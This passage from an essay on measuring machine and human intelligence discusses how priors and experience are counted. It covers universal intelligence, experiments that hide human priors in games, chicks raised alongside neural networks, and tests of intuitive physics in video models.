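People do not learn this way. Juliani and colleagues give the example of someone who learns badminton faster after learning tennis, and squash faster still after both. Language models don't learn this way either, since they start each task with everything they retained from pretraining. Chollet mentions pretraining as one way for systems to do well on benchmarks without much ability to generalize, so he clearly thinks evaluators should account for it. But he does not say in the paper whether pretraining belongs in P or E.

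The answer depends on when the evaluator starts counting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's architecture and training code contain 5% of a task's solution, pretraining supplies another 85%, and examples in the prompt supply the last 10%. If the count starts before pretraining and the model wastes nothing, P is 0.05 and E is 0.95. If it starts after pretraining, the 85% moves from experience to priors, so P is 0.90 and E is 0.10. P + E is 1 either way, but the limit on difficulty, 1 − P, falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

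Real models need to see many things more than once. If this one learned each relevant piece of information only at the tenth exposure, pretraining would contribute 8.5 to E instead of 0.85. This difference disappears if the count starts after pretraining, because P includes only what the model contains by then, however long it took to learn.

| Start of the count | Exposures needed in pretraining | P | E | Highest possible score |
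|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Before pretraining | 10 | 0.05 | 8.60 | 0.11 |
| After pretraining | 1 or 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The same finished model can therefore have very different scores. An early start is reasonable for measuring the efficiency of the whole training process, and a late start for measuring how well the finished model learns a new task.

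The same problem arises for people, because evolution shaped them before birth. If we count experience from birth, what evolution supplied is a prior, but if we counted from the first animals, people would have almost no priors and hundreds of millions of years of experience. One could treat pretraining as the model's version of evolution and put both in P.

Pretraining is like evolution in that it happens before the learner meets the task and affects how the learner responds to new examples. But it is more like schooling in the information it can supply. Evolution passes on mostly old and general information, which cannot include chess openings, whereas pretraining text can include them, along with textbooks and discussions of the test itself. Since P counts only relevant information, a newborn's prior for a chess problem is small despite the length of evolution, while a language model's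 may be very large.

Evaluators can choose where to start counting experience, but they should use the same starting point for people and machines. If the count starts with the first example of the task, an adult's schooling and a model's pretraining are both priors. If it starts at birth for the person and before pretraining for the model, both are experience. An evaluator who counted the model's pretraining as experience but ignored the adult's 20 years of learning would be comparing everything the model was trained on with only the adult's practice at the task.

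### Universal intelligence

An earlier measure uses much of the same mathematics but has no penalty for priors. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. Their formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

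Universal intelligence = the sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and it is at most 1. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet calls H. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The weights also avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when all possibilities are equally likely.

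A system with only a narrow skill scores very low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score below a simple program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. This is because chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others.

The two measures differ most clearly over lookup tables. Chollet uses a table to illustrate skill without much intelligence. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of answers, as long as it succeeds widely. Their measure still penalizes practice, because an agent usually loses reward while it is learning, but it does not penalize built-in knowledge. In an environment that rewarded correct answers from the start, learner B from the example above would probably come first,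 then A, then C. Chollet's formula ranks them A, C, B.

Other researchers have questioned the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

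### Whether anyone can compute these quantities

No procedure can compute algorithmic complexity for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop running, and no general method can determine that. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls this a major limitation of universal intelligence, and it also applies to Chollet's formula.

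Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but this is of limited use for Chollet's measure because P and E depend on differences between two complexities. If we know only that one number is at most 1,000 and another is at most 600, we can't work out the difference between them.

One reply is to use a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does this for letter sequences. On its scale, the sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter report that people have taken the test with reasonable results. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests a similar change to universal intelligence, giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly. *An Approximation of the Universal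 Intelligence Measure* (2011) also looks for a substitute, since the original measure is unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

Others have tried to estimate difficulty without using shortest programs. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) measures difficulty by how much information someone would need, beyond the training data, to pick out the models that generalize well. For example, if one in every 1,024 models that fit the data generalizes well, finding such a model takes 10 bits of extra information. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) estimates this quantity for a stated set of candidate models. Recognizing the photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, takes less extra information if the candidates are all convolutional networks than if they are neural networks of any kind, because restricting the candidates already supplies some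 of it. This is a practical way to compare how much bias tasks require, but an evaluator would still have to find out how much a particular learner has.

Chollet's solution is to avoid calculating P. He recommends comparing only learners with similar priors, choosing a skill level that all of them can reach, and measuring how much experience each one needs to reach it. A later ARC test uses the number of actions a player takes as a rough measure of experience. This approach is much easier to carry out, but it assumes that the priors are similar, which is doubtful when comparing a person with an AI system trained on much of the web.

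### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to define complexity, researchers must choose a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs all the programs. A standard theorem shows that switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes complexity by at most a constant. This is because any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, which adds only its own length.

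The constant can still matter a lot when solutions are short. Suppose a puzzle's solution takes 1,000 bits on one machine, 800 of them for a routine that recognizes symmetry. A learner with this routine built in needs only the other 200 bits, so its P is 0.8. Now suppose a second machine has the same routine as a basic instruction. The solution takes 200 bits on that machine whether or not the learner has the routine, so P is 0. The learner hasn't changed, but its prior is now built into the machine used to measure it. If the solution took a million bits, the same 800 would barely change P.

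The problem is worse for universal intelligence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking of agents. For any rule of behavior that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the left button, there is an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the rule but never rewards it again after one deviation. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short description and so receives a very large weight. Agents that break the rule then score badly, however capable they are in other environments.

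This method can bring any computable rule arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. It can also bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, arbitrarily close to the lowest. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence scores are entirely subjective.

Leike and Hutter's proof relies on contrived machines, and Legg and Hutter had earlier suggested allowing only very simple ones. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one. The proof does not directly apply to Chollet's formula, in which the evaluator chooses the tasks and their values openly. An evaluator using that formula can reduce the remaining problem by fixing one simple machine in advance and checking whether another gives the same ranking of learners.

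### The human-centred scope

Chollet wants researchers to test general AI on tasks that matter to people and to use human intelligence as the reference. His formula also allows other tasks, but he recommends these because human intelligence is specialized. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They solve packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with activities as different as swimming and mountain climbing but would not help on the surface of Venus.

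In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) argue for tests that suit any kind of mind. They point out that a small program written in 2003 scored fairly well on many IQ tests, although nobody would call it intelligent. Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about the test-taker that may be false for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose keeping the task the same for everyone and changing only the interface, as an examiner might read questions aloud to a blind person.

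In an early trial of this idea, people did not clearly outperform some standard learning programs on the same exercises. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo take this to mean that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They are probably right, but their judgment uses human intelligence as a reference, much as Chollet recommends. They also say that people typically score much better when an exercise appears as a picture than when the same information appears as a string of characters, so the display affects how much of their visual knowledge people can use.

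## Experiments that hide what people already know

Researchers can't remove an adult's priors, but they can make some of them useless by changing how a task looks while keeping its rules the same. If people then do much worse, they were relying on knowledge that the original appearance let them use. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used this method to estimate how much several kinds of prior matter.

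### A platform game without its visual cues

In their game, the player climbs ladders and crosses platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door. Landing on spikes, touching an angry pink creature or falling off the lowest platform restarts the game, and the only reward comes at the end. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure, its reward or the shortest path to the goal. For each version they recruited 120 new players online, asked them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, and told them nothing about the goal.

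| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Objects drawn with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
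| All of these cues hidden | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

In the version with misleading pictures, coins and ice cream replaced the creature and the spikes, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like hazards. People found this version harder than one with no pictures.

The order in which people visited objects helps explain the delay. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. The pictures had let people guess what to do before they tried anything.

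With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the people who quit were struggling most, the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

The version with decoys also used plain blocks, and the version with mismatched platforms also had the textured background. The plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added another 3.4. The textured background alone added 2.9 minutes, and the mismatched platforms added another 2.9. If these effects added up, players would have taken about 13.5 minutes with everything hidden. They actually took 20, which suggests that players who lose one cue can partly make up for it with the others.

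Priors can also make people do worse. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the empty space around them held hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How much of the human advantage this explains

People often learn a video game in minutes, while a machine may need days of play. Dubey and colleagues tested what such comparisons measure, using a simpler game that a machine could finish. Forty people needed about 3,000 actions on average to finish it. Another 40 needed about 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were and what players could do with them. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error and here had a built-in drive to explore, needed about 4 million actions for either version.

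On these figures, people were about 1,300 times as efficient as the agent in the original game and about 600 times as efficient in the redrawn one. The rules, the agent and the kind of people recruited were the same, so the difference comes from the artwork. A finding that people learn a game a thousand times faster than machines therefore partly reflects how well the game's pictures match what people already know.

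The remaining factor of 600 reflects priors as well as learning ability. Players of the redrawn game could still see separate objects, assume that things fall, and use the arrow keys without thinking. The experiment can't show how much of their advantage came from these priors and how much from a better way of learning.

The agent also had a prior. It did about equally well on versions of the small game that hid the meanings of objects, the objects themselves, or the difference between platforms and empty space. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image alike. The figure of 4 million actions is favorable to the agent because it averages only the runs in which the agent succeeded.

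This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The full-sized game was too hard for the agents of 2018, which started with no knowledge of keys or doors. Some newer agents have that knowledge. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent that uses a vision-language model, a system trained on pictures and text, to choose which of its past experiences to learn from. When the researchers swapped the pictures shown to that model, for example by drawing keys as lava, but left the agent's own view of the game unchanged, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. Misleading pictures had slowed people down in much the same way in 2018.

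### Innate and learned priors in adult players

All the players in these experiments were adults, or at least old enough to work online. They had learned that keys open doors and that spikes are dangerous. Replacing a key with a plain block hides this learned knowledge, along with anything innate that might help a person recognize or use the object.

The time that players lose when a prior stops working shows how much they depended on it, but not where it came from. In two further versions of the platform game, the researchers either turned the whole picture on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys. Players took about three minutes in both cases, with no significant difference between them, even though expectations about falling may have early origins and people learn what arrow keys do from using computers.

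Dubey and colleagues nevertheless suggest a link with infancy, because the priors they rank as most important in the game are also those that infants acquire first. In the game, hiding objects among decoys hurt players' performance most, followed by removing visual similarity. Infants see objects as connected wholes by about two months and group similar things at three to five months, but recognize particular objects quickly and accurately only at about 18 to 24 months.

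The match is suggestive, but the ranking depends on total times that include more than one change. The separate effects calculated above are all between 2.5 and 3.4 minutes, which is a weak basis for ranking them. The object prior in the game also differs from the one in core knowledge theory, which is that infants expect objects to move in certain ways. The players assumed that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and they could have learned this from games, since designers usually draw attention to the things that matter.

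### A learner with a built-in theory of games

Researchers can also give human priors to a machine instead of taking them away from people. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game-playing program called EMPA, whose assumptions resemble people's intuitive theories about objects and agents. The paper describes the human priors that EMPA was meant to imitate as products of "evolution, development and culture", so it doesn't claim that all of them are innate.

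EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen, their positions and the events that occur between them, so it does not have to interpret an image. It also assumes that the Video Game Description Language, a simple notation for games of this kind, can express the game's rules. In the part of the language that EMPA uses, objects may move on their own, chase others or avoid them. They affect each other only by touching, which is also one of Spelke's principles for objects. A collision can have any of 14 effects, such as destroying or transforming an object, and the player wins or loses when the number of objects of some type reaches zero.

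At the start of a game, EMPA treats all the rule sets it can express as equally likely. It then favors those that best predict what it sees. To learn more, it plans moves that bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. To win, it simulates the results of possible moves under the most probable rules and breaks the goal into smaller steps.

The researchers tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. Everyone saw objects as plain colored blocks, and the researchers shuffled the colors between players so that a color such as red would not consistently mean danger. They measured efficiency by multiplying the fraction of levels a player completed by the number of levels completed per action. On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people, which is a wide range for calling two learners comparable. It did better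 than people on roughly two thirds of the games. But Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when networks like Double DQN are still acting at random. Tsividis and colleagues use this gap to estimate the benefit of human-like priors, which they put at potentially a thousandfold gain in efficiency. They do not present Double DQN as a serious competitor.

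Much of that gain comes from what EMPA's designers built into it and the language it uses. The test games were written in the same language that EMPA uses to form its theories, so the right answer was nearly always among the possibilities it considered. EMPA still had a lot to learn, because with 10 kinds of object the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, and picking out one takes about 125 bits. But it never had to discover that the screen contains objects or that contact between them matters. Chollet's formula would count this built-in knowledge as a large prior, whereas a comparison based on actions alone leaves it out.

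EMPA's methods of exploring and planning were also essential. When the researchers replaced its exploration with largely random moves, or removed parts of its planner, in many games it failed to win a single level. Chollet does not want to penalize learning strategies, but EMPA's exploration is not purely a learning strategy, because it works by making objects touch, which is useful only if one already knows that contact causes things to happen. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

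Although colored blocks hid what the objects in these games were, people still brought knowledge about games that EMPA lacked. Games almost always have just one way to win, but EMPA lacked this knowledge, so it sometimes kept searching for others after winning. *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning* (Pouncy and Gershman, 2022) found that people have biases about the likely content of a game's rules, as well as their form. Adding biases about content to a learner of this type made it learn more like a person.

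Adults also differ in how they explore. *Language and Experience* (2025) compared people with a model that also chooses actions for the information they will provide. The model solved all 10 of the study's unfamiliar games, and the median person solved nine. In a game that required trying many combinations of objects, a quarter of the people tested the combinations systematically and were about as efficient as the model, but 40% solved fewer than two of the four levels.

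### Masking cues for people and current models

Language models learn a great deal in pretraining, so researchers now use similar methods on them. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning, so the paper changes the spelling while preserving the patterns a solver needs. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in the suffix meaning "without" depends on the last vowel of the word, so the letter swaps keep related vowels paired.

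The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. In a randomized trial with 172 people, scores also fell, by 5.7%, probably because the new spellings looked strange. A mask can therefore make a task harder for reasons other than hiding knowledge. Subtracting the drop in people's scores from the drop in the models' scores would not correct for this, because the people attempted only six of the easier puzzles.

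*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between 32 people and eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, using games from the collection on which Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA. People saw colored squares, while the models read a text description giving each object's color and position. On levels they solved, people typically needed about 73 steps to win for the first time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro needed 65. A version of EMPA needed about 312, and Double DQN about 4,700. Botos, Kumar and colleagues had first corrected seven errors in an earlier version of the Double DQN code, including one that limited its random exploration to two of six actions.

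These times leave out levels that a player never solved, which can make a weak player look efficient. Qwen3.5-9B had a time of 61 steps, shorter than people's, but it solved only 12 of 108 levels. People solved 75% of their levels, and the most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%. These solve rates are also hard to compare, because the models had to win a level twice in a row to reach the next one, while people moved on after a minute whether or not they had won.

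The models learned some unfamiliar games about as quickly as people, though no one had built a theory of games into them. But their instructions included a general description of such games and hints about how to discover the rules, and Botos and colleagues say they could not control for what the models had learned in pretraining. Tsividis and colleagues had left open whether machines could acquire priors like EMPA's from experience instead of having them built in. These results suggest that machines can, though the experience includes a vast amount of human writing.

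Hiding this knowledge from a language model is difficult because the replacement labels can have their own meanings. In one game, DeepSeek V3.2 died after touching an object labeled "GOLD", then wrote that gold might be a treasure. Human players saw only a colored square, and the researchers had told them that the colors gave no clue to the rules.

Meaningless labels cause other problems. *Lomekwi* (2026) compares three kinds of label in a test of tool discovery with Claude Opus, and reports that single letters worked best. Invented words such as "skond" led the model to imagine an entire fantasy game around them. With random strings of letters and digits, it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist.

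A model may also recognize a familiar problem without its usual names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) hid the meaningful names in a set of planning problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still identified four of the problem types. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it had with the names visible, while the older GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks overall to none. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning when the names were hidden, so its scores alone don't show most of the help the names had given it.

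## Experiments that give machines an infant's or animal's experience

Researchers can also control what a machine has experienced. They start with a neural network that has no built-in knowledge of objects, train it only on what a newborn animal could have seen, and check whether it acquires an ability the animal has.

Such experiments test a common argument for innate knowledge, that newborns must be born with an ability because they see too little to learn it. If a network learns the ability from the same input, the input contained enough information and the argument fails. The animal may still have been born with the ability, since showing that something can be learned doesn't show that the animal learned it. A network's failure is weaker evidence, because the network may be a poor learner.

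### Chicks raised with one object

Experimenters can't raise human infants in a bare room, but they can raise chicks in one, because chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to whatever they see in their first days and try to stay near it. Experimenters can therefore find out what a chick recognizes by watching where it goes.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from an experiment that one of the team, Justin Wood, published in 2013. Wood hatched the chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each one to its own white chamber with a screen on each of two walls. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one about 8 centimeters long, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees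 every six seconds.

In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new object on the other for 20 minutes of every hour. A chick passed a trial if it spent more time near the familiar object. That object appeared in 12 ranges of view, 11 of which were new to the chick. The new object always appeared at the angle the chick was used to, so on most trials the new object was a closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen before than the familiar object was.

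*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that newborn chicks scored 79% when they saw a familiar object from the usual angle and 69% when they saw it from new angles. Guessing would score 50%. Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognizing objects from any angle.

### Networks raised in a copy of the chamber

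Pandey, Lee and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine. Wood had raised chicks in four conditions, each with one of two objects seen from the front or the side. For each condition, the researchers moved a simulated animal around the virtual chamber and recorded 10,000 images from its point of view. Every network began with random connections and trained on images from only one condition.

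The images had no labels, so the networks used self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. In one such method, SimCLR, a network learns to produce similar representations for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar representations for different images.

After training, the researchers froze each network and added a simple classifier, which learned to use the network's output to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on labeled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of view and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every range. Convolutional networks trained with five different learning methods had average accuracies between 68.5% and 82.6%.

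Some of this success came from the networks' design. The researchers also tested networks that had no training at all, apart from the classifier:

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from image sequences | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Even before training, the 34-layer network scored higher than the chicks on new views. The scores are hard to compare, because a chick may recognize an object and still wander off, while a classifier always gives an answer. The improvement from training is more informative. The 4-layer network began close to chance and gained about 25 points, which is good evidence that views of a single object contain enough information to learn from.

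This small network learned from the order of the images by making its representations of images seen within about 300 milliseconds of each other more alike, because successive views usually show the same thing. The researchers used the same method with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. They lack the built-in spatial assumptions of convolutional networks. After training on 80,000 images per condition, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better.

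The chicks largely agreed on which views were harder. To test whether the same views were hard for the networks, Pandey, Lee and colleagues correlated each network's scores across the 12 ranges with the chicks' average scores. All the networks that learned from image sequences, except the smallest transformer, matched the average pattern at least as well as a typical chick did. They included both convolutional networks and transformers, but some of the same researchers have since cited work in which only transformers shared the chicks' successes and failures.

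Wood and his coauthors now reject his 2013 conclusion. They think newborns have a general mechanism for learning from what they see over time, and that this mechanism is enough to explain how the chicks recognized objects.

### How far the comparison holds

The classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it learned from labeled images of both objects at many angles, whereas each chick had seen one object from one angle, without labels. Pandey and colleagues reply that the classifier only measures information already present in the frozen network. They also trained classifiers on a single range of views, and these scored lower but still well above chance.

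They then removed the labels altogether and added a decoder that learned to reconstruct images of the familiar object. If the network recognized that object, the decoder should make larger errors on the new one. It did for the convolutional network and three of the four transformers. This answers the objection in principle, but the effect was small. The reported statistics imply a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation for the convolutional network, and less for the transformers.

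An experiment without a classifier gave much worse results. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, let 312 artificial agents move around the virtual chamber, with a built-in reward for seeing new things. They scored the agents as Wood had scored the chicks, by where they spent their time. Only 5% of the agents learned to recognize the object from new angles, compared with 87% of the chicks. Another 21% preferred the wrong object, which looked more like the images they remembered. The agents had to learn to move and to form an attachment as well as to see, so they may have failed to behave like chicks even if their networks contained the right visual information.

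The simulated animal that gathered the training images was also a rough substitute for a real chick. It followed a script, keeping its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber, then stopping and turning its head in every direction. It never saw its own wings or feet. Pandey and colleagues say they meant to capture what a chick could see in the chamber, not what any particular chick saw, and suggest that future studies link the virtual camera to a real chick's head.

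The amount of experience is difficult to match too. Pandey and colleagues assume that an animal's visual system learns about 10 times per second and that newborns sleep half the time. By that estimate, a chick receives about 3 million images in its first week, far more than the 80,000 in the largest training set. But the networks went through that set 100 times, for a total of 8 million exposures, so they may have had more practice than the chicks, though on fewer different images.

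Convolution is itself a prior, as the untrained networks' scores show. The researchers answer this objection mainly with the transformers. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) found in an earlier report, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, that a convolutional network with the same learning method did 7.3% better, perhaps because of its built-in spatial bias, but that the transformers still learned the task without this bias.

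Removing convolution doesn't remove every prior. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) asked whether transformers would group unfamiliar objects by shape, as chicks do, or by color. Untrained transformers grouped them by color. Most of those trained on views of one object in a virtual chamber grouped them by shape instead, but transformers didn't learn to do this when the researchers shuffled the order of the images, and usually didn't when the camera could not move freely. Convolutional networks learned to group by shape in nearly all the restricted-movement conditions, so in this case a stronger prior made up for less varied experience.

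The transformers' training also used data augmentation, which can reflect a developer's knowledge. In a separate test with videos from adults' head cameras, only two kinds of augmentation led transformers to group objects by shape: removing the color and changing it at random. Both build in the assumption that color matters little. The researchers then replaced these augmentations with a filter modeled on the human eye, which kept color only in a small central area. Transformers learned shape with this filter, but not when the colored area was much larger. If real eyes have the same effect, the evolved design of the retina may provide part of what a newborn needs to learn shape.

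Pandey, Lee and colleagues add that the details of convolution may not need to be innate. Like Spelke, they point to spontaneous activity in the retina before birth, which in simulations can produce connections like those in a convolutional network. They suggest that a general learning mechanism might build these connections before the animal sees anything. By Spelke's definition, the resulting ability would still be innate.

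### What experience can and can't change

If chicks learn to recognize objects from experience, the wrong kind of experience should prevent it. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised 12 chicks with a line drawing of an object and 11 with the same object in normal color and shading. After more than 100 hours with the drawing, the 12 chicks performed at chance overall when tested with line drawings, although four did somewhat better. All 11 chicks that saw the object with color and shading recognized it. This fits the view that object recognition is learned, but an innate ability could also need normal input to develop.

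Experience made much less difference to object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks with an object that nothing ever hid. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the first minute.

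The researchers then raised four chicks in a virtual world where objects broke the rule. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times. In the tests, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden, so the chicks got no further evidence. All four waited mostly by the screen where they had last seen it, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

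The teleporting was perfectly predictable, so a network trained to predict such scenes would presumably learn to expect the object behind the other screen. The chicks didn't learn this, even though learning it would have helped them find the object they were attached to. Their failure is better evidence for a knowledge prior than success in a normal world, where an innate expectation and a learned one would lead to the same behavior.

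Four chicks in each world is a very small sample, though the researchers collected many trials from each bird. Visible violations have a different effect. Wood, Ullman and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that jump about in plain view develop impaired object permanence, so the chicks' expectation seems to depend on some kinds of experience while resisting others. Spelke and Justin Wood co-wrote this study, so Wood's doubts about innate object recognition don't extend to everything chicks know about objects.

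### A child's supply of images and words

Researchers can record some of what children see, though they can't control it. The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* that general-purpose networks trained on these videos without labels have learned useful representations of objects.

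SAYCam's 472 hours of video equal about 39 days of visual experience for a child who is awake 12 hours a day. Su and colleagues compare this with the more than 1.73 million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. That is about 3,700 times as much, and the same child would need almost 400 years to watch it.

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, entrants train a language model on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. A stricter track allows 10 million. Large language models usually train on trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the challenge's upper limit.

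The organizers reported that the winning models in the first round outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. This is evidence against the claim that 100 million words are too few for a machine to learn much grammar. But entrants could train on the same text many times, and the text included written material that young children would not come across. The results are therefore better evidence of how much text a machine needs than of how children learn.

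### Intuitive physics from video

Infants' expectations about objects are central to the theory of core knowledge, so a machine that learned these expectations from video would weaken the case that they must be built in. Researchers can test a machine for them much as psychologists test infants, by comparing its responses to possible and impossible events.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studied the first version of V-JEPA. The model is trained to predict an abstract representation of a hidden part of a video instead of its exact pixels. It learns these representations without being given a list of objects or physical laws. The researchers measured the model's surprise as the difference between the representation it predicted for the next frames and its representation of the actual frames.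 They then showed it pairs of videos that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen reappeared. They counted the model as correct if its surprise was higher for the impossible video.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks, a model that predicted pixels and two large models trained mainly on text all scored close to chance on IntPhys. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of online instructional videos still scored above chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine doesn't need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

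The results support this conclusion for some principles more than others. A smaller version of V-JEPA, which the researchers trained five times, clearly outperformed untrained networks on object permanence and continuity. But it did not do significantly better on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. Both are close to principles that Spelke attributes to infants. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model processes too few frames per second to capture such events.

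For each model and principle, they also showed whatever amount of earlier video gave the best score before measuring surprise. Every model got the same advantage, but the scores therefore show the best each one could do.

A later and more realistic test gave very different results. IntPhys 2 adds moving cameras, changing light and more natural obstacles. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and compared it with three other video models:

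| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same children's videos | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours, mostly from the web | 52% |
| People | | 96% |

All four models were at or near chance, so the table can't show whether a child's video is better or worse than other video for learning physics. V-JEPA 2 had thousands of times as much data and did no better. A model's surprise also varied so similarly in possible and impossible videos that small fluctuations could change the answer. The contrast with the 98% on IntPhys suggests that whatever V-JEPA had learned worked only in fairly simple scenes.

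These results are also weak evidence that infants need innate knowledge of physics. The human score did not come from infants, who might not pass IntPhys 2 either. SAYCam covers only a small part of what a child sees, and it starts at six months, when infants already have many of these expectations. Children also push, drop and throw things and see what happens, which a video model cannot do. Su and colleagues think that data on a child's own movements may be what is missing.

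### Core knowledge in multimodal models

Multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, often handle difficult questions about charts or geometry. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models also have the simpler knowledge that people acquire first. The researchers wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities, and gave them to 230 models. In a test of object permanence, for example, a video might show someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and moving the cups around, and the model had to say where the ball was.

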